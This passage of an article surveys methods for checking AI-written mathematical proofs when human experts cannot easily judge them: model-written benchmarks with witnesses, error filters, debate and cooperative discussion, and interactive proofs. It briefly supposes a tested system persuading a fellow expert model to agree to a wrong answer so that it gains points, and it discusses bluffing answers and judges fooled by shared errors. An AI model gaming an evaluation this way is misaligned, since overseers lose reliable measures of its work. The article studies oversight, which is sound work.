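Even then, a person may be able to confirm that an answer is wrong. Suppose a 50-page proof relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The claim holds for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few values will probably believe it. If somebody suggests *n* = 40, the reader only has to confirm that

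40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41²

Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness. A witness proves an error, and a person can check it against a short excerpt of the answer. Their method accepts an answer if no rival model produces a valid witness against it within a fixed budget. This standard is weaker than correctness, because a wrong answer passes if no rival model finds the error.

Their benchmark has no answer key, and AI models write the questions:

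1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and the answer. One confirmed fault removes the question.
3. Another model answers the question or admits that it can't.
4. The question's author accepts this answer or alleges a specific fault, which may be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
5. The two models argue about the allegation for up to five turns each, and models not involved in the dispute vote on it.
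6. If the vote is not unanimous, a person decides.

Eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the other models' questions. Of the 2,464 attempts, 1,897 were on questions that survived step 2. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and disputed 618. The voting models settled nearly all the disputes and left 44 for people. People also ruled on 17 claims about the questions and the question-writing models' own answers, and on 125 claims from earlier runs. The rulings took about 90 hours, or half an hour each if that total includes the earlier runs, compared with about four to six hours for a First Proof referee's report.

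The wins and losses produce a rating for each model, much as in chess. If a model has answering strength *β* and a question has difficulty *θ*, the chance that the model's answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^−(*β* − *θ*))

The chance is 50% when *β* equals *θ*, 73% when *β* is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Nobody has to estimate a question's difficulty in advance, because it is calculated from which models failed the question. Each model also gets a rating for how often the other models fail its questions.

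The answering ratings put the models in much the same order as three mathematics competitions from 2025, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But the models were so unequal that almost any sensible test would have ordered them roughly correctly. On one of the competitions, GPT-3.5 scored 6% and the four strongest models scored 89% to 96%. Those four were also close together in the answering ratings, and a benchmark for frontier systems has to separate models like these.

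To test whether the method would work with judges much weaker than the systems under test, Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with weaker models. The ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence, because people had directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes. A comparison with the stronger GPT-5.4 is more informative. If GPT-5.4's judgments are taken as correct, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right.

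The sample questions resemble exercises from university courses, such as finding the singular points of the curve *y*³ = *x*⁵ − *x*⁴. Qualified people can solve these, so the experiment did not test the method in the post-comprehension regime. In that regime, the method would rely on the assumption that nearly every wrong answer contains an error that some model will find and a person can confirm.

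### Reading only what survives a filter

Experts can also keep judging complete answers but read fewer wrong ones if an automatic filter rejects some first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter by its true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false negative rate (FNR), the share of right answers it rejects. Right answers to hard problems are rare, so Nie, Ye and colleagues cap the FNR at a low value, such as 5%, and then make the TNR as high as possible.

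Suppose a system produces 100 answers, of which 30 are right, and the filter has a TNR of 70% and an FNR of 5%.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rejected | 1.5 | 49 | 50.5 |
| Left to read | 28.5 | 21 | 49.5 |

About 58% of the remaining answers are right. If *p* is the share of right answers before filtering, the number an expert reads for each right one is

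1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR))

In the example, experts check 1.7 answers for each right one they find, compared with 3.3 without the filter. If only 3 answers in 100 were right, the filter would reduce that number from 33 to 11. At First Proof's 1.5 expert-days per solution, the filter in the table would save about 76 of 150 expert-days. The real saving would be smaller, because referees can stop reading a wrong answer at the first fatal error.

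Nie and colleagues' filter, OSVerify, separates finding errors from judging them. A model splits a solution into two parts and each part into two more. It then looks for errors in the whole solution and in each piece. For each suspected error, a model judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. The filter rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a set threshold.

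The separation helps because a named error is easier to judge than a whole solution. Nie and colleagues measured this on First Proof solutions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at telling right solutions from wrong ones and 0.90 at telling serious errors from other objections. This supports the premise of Marro and colleagues' method, although another AI model labeled the errors.

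The next table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b removed with the FNR capped at 5%.

| Test set | Wrong solutions | Right solutions | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, a university competition | 58 | 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 163 | 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof | 59 | 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

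On First Proof, experts would still have to read about 38 of the 59 wrong solutions after voting, 25 after OSVerify and 22 after OSVerify with training. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker, so current frontier models might remove more of the wrong solutions.

The true rate of false rejections could exceed the 5% cap. With 35 right solutions, the cap allows one false rejection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same solutions they reported results for. When they instead set a threshold using separate Putnam solutions, the filter rejected 2 of 50 right solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones, which is reassuring for competition problems.

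False rejections can also distort a benchmark's ranking. Suppose system A solves 30% of the problems and system B solves 33%, but B writes unusual proofs. If the filter rejects 2% of A's right answers and 15% of B's, A scores 29.4% and B scores 28.1%, so A wrongly ranks higher. To detect this, experts would have to read a random sample of each system's rejected answers, which would take up some of the time the filter saves.

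A filter also needs a rule for what counts as a serious error. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with frontier models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but every main result still held after correction. A filter that rejected any paper with a substantive mistake would have discarded 11 true results.

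### How many errors models catch

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models spot errors. Specialists marked 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems step by step, and judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake. The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including three rounds of review.

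Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as verifiers, scoring each on the average of its accuracy on right steps and on wrong ones. GPT-5 scored highest, at 86.5%, while GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones, as calculated from its score and a second reported measure that penalises uneven performance. Other weak verifiers also accepted nearly every step.

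GPT-5.4 mini, a newer small model, flags around 90% of the wrong steps in at least one of eight runs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had it rewrite each proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check them one at a time. On Hard2Verify, this caught about as many errors as reading the whole solution but raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, it caught considerably more than reading the whole text. The papers' authors had found and disclosed those errors themselves, so the test doesn't measure how many unnoticed errors a model would catch, and any it did find would count as false alarms.

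*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports worse results. It compares models' reasons for rejecting a proof with those of experts. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs when a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts'. Across all models, this requirement lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Some models had therefore rejected invalid proofs for incorrect or incomplete reasons, which gives little assurance that they will judge the next proof correctly.

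Tests of verifiers also need an answer key, and Hard2Verify's contained mistakes. Nie and colleagues re-examined it and changed the labels of 5 of its 42 "valid" solutions to "invalid". One of the five concerned a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It contained the false claim that every cut must run the full width or height, which would leave parallel strips. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut in two by a vertical line. The vertical cut stops at the middle of the horizontal one, where only two of the pieces have a corner.

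With the original labels, a perfect verifier would have appeared to reject 12% of valid solutions. Anyone enforcing a 5% cap on these rejections would have had to make the verifier more lenient, and it would then have accepted more wrong solutions.

### Debate and a cooperative alternative

Researchers have also studied how a weak judge can choose between two stronger models that disagree. In a debate, each model defends its answer for several rounds and the judge picks a winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. But the models compete to persuade the judge, who may not be able to follow the argument.

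Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative procedure. Two expert models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the specific point that divides them, updates its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds. The judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

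The test used 620 questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two expert models was right. The experts were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were much smaller models.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent explanations | 57.0% |
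| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better. Cooperative discussion scored higher, but always taking the stronger expert's answer would have been slightly more accurate and required no discussion or judge.

That shortcut requires knowing which expert is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a sample in which each expert was right about half the time. The discussion still led to the right answer in 66% to 77% of cases on GPQA and 60% to 67% on SuperGPQA, so it does more than defer to the better model. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did so in 34% to 52% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than chance there, apparently because they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this,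 because experts who agreed on a right answer would be marked wrong if the key was wrong.

The judges contributed very little. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge Jiang and colleagues examined most closely, accepted 605 of 607 answers the experts had agreed on. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often the experts agree on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". With stronger judges, the method lost its advantage and debate did slightly better.

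The procedure also assumes that the experts are honest. If a benchmark used the procedure for grading and the system under test was one of the experts, it could gain points by persuading the other expert to agree to a wrong answer, which the judge would almost certainly accept.

### Errors with no local sign

The fifth solution that Nie and colleagues relabelled omitted half of the required argument but contained no false step. The missing half was a proof of an upper bound, which takes a full page in the official solution. A critic can report such an omission only if it can identify the missing part as necessary. To decide whether the critic is right, a judge then has to understand the whole problem rather than quickly check one step.

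Marro and colleagues acknowledge that some claims don't fit their method, such as a claim that an object exists with no way given to construct it. If a system claims that a certain graph exists but gives no example, a critic would have to refute it by proving that no such graph exists, which may be harder than answering the original question. Their rules let a critic object that an answer is too incomplete to check. This rule catches bluffs but also penalises correct answers that are too brief for the judges.

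Research judgements are harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues' table agent ruled out a whole class of signals after testing too few of them, yet every sentence in its account of the experiments could be accurate. Deciding how many would have been enough takes someone who knows the field.

### Errors that every judge misses

Like a panel of human experts, a panel of models can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Suppose each of five critics misses 30% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is

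0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

Suppose instead that no current model notices 10% of errors. Each critic may still miss 30% overall, but the five together now miss about 10%, forty times as many as before. Testing the critics one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Repeated judgements from one model miss some of the same errors. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes on each First Proof solution from 16 to 64, the share of wrong solutions removed stayed at 35.6%.

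There is less evidence about different models. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so they may have been subtle. A more telling case is a recent proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. According to Nie and colleagues, OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. This is one case, chosen by the filter's developers, but it shows that models from two companies can repeatedly miss the same error.

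Contradictions between accepted answers give a partial check. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among the strongest models, the rate was no more than 0.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. It could also mean that strong models make the same mistakes, since two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. The procedure can miss such shared mistakes because a question's author will normally accept an answer that repeats the author's own mistake.

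### From known answers to unknown ones

Researchers can measure a filter's error rates only on problems with known answers, so they have to assume that the same rates hold for other problems. That assumption can be far off. Nie and colleagues found that, with training, OSVerify removed 90% of wrong Putnam solutions but only 62% of wrong First Proof solutions.

Suppose a benchmark's maker measured the filter on Putnam problems and then used it on 100 research proofs, of which 10 were right.

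| | Expected from Putnam | At the First Proof rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs left | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong proofs left | 9.4 | 33.9 |
| Share of remaining proofs that are right | 50% | 22% |

The maker would plan for experts to read 19 proofs, but 43 would pass. The experts would notice the extra proofs because they read everything that passes. If the maker instead counted every surviving proof as correct, the system would score 43% rather than its true 10%. The table also assumes that the FNR stays at 5%, but a threshold set on competition answers could reject a larger share of correct research answers.

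Weak models are an imperfect substitute for experts in these tests. Small and large models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes that a mathematician would catch. Some arguments may also mislead a mathematician but not a small model.

Experts can check directly for missed errors by reading a random sample of the answers that passed without objection. If they read 60 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. At First Proof's pace, reading those 60 answers would take 90 expert-days, 1.5 times as many as the June refereeing. Sampling also works only while experts can judge a complete answer, and they may not be able to in the post-comprehension regime.

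### Tests that don't depend on a judge's skill

For some claims, a simple program can limit the chance of being fooled by a far more capable system. Suppose a model claims that two graphs are different and not one graph with its points labelled in two ways. The program secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the model which graph it started from. If the graphs are different, a sufficiently capable model can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both equally well and the model can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is

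1 / 2²³ ≈ 1 in 8.4 million

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Merlin-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks with this kind of guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 62 of them and GPT-5.6 Terra about 41. Some failures had little to do with mathematics. In 17.5% of its runs on the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol mishandled the protocol, its tools or its time.

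The guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, as long as the program has no bugs and its choices stay secret. But someone has to design a protocol for each kind of claim, and Merlin-Bench covers only 15 kinds of problem. No such protocol can establish that a research proposal is worth funding. The nearest equivalent for an ordinary written proof is to translate it into Lean.
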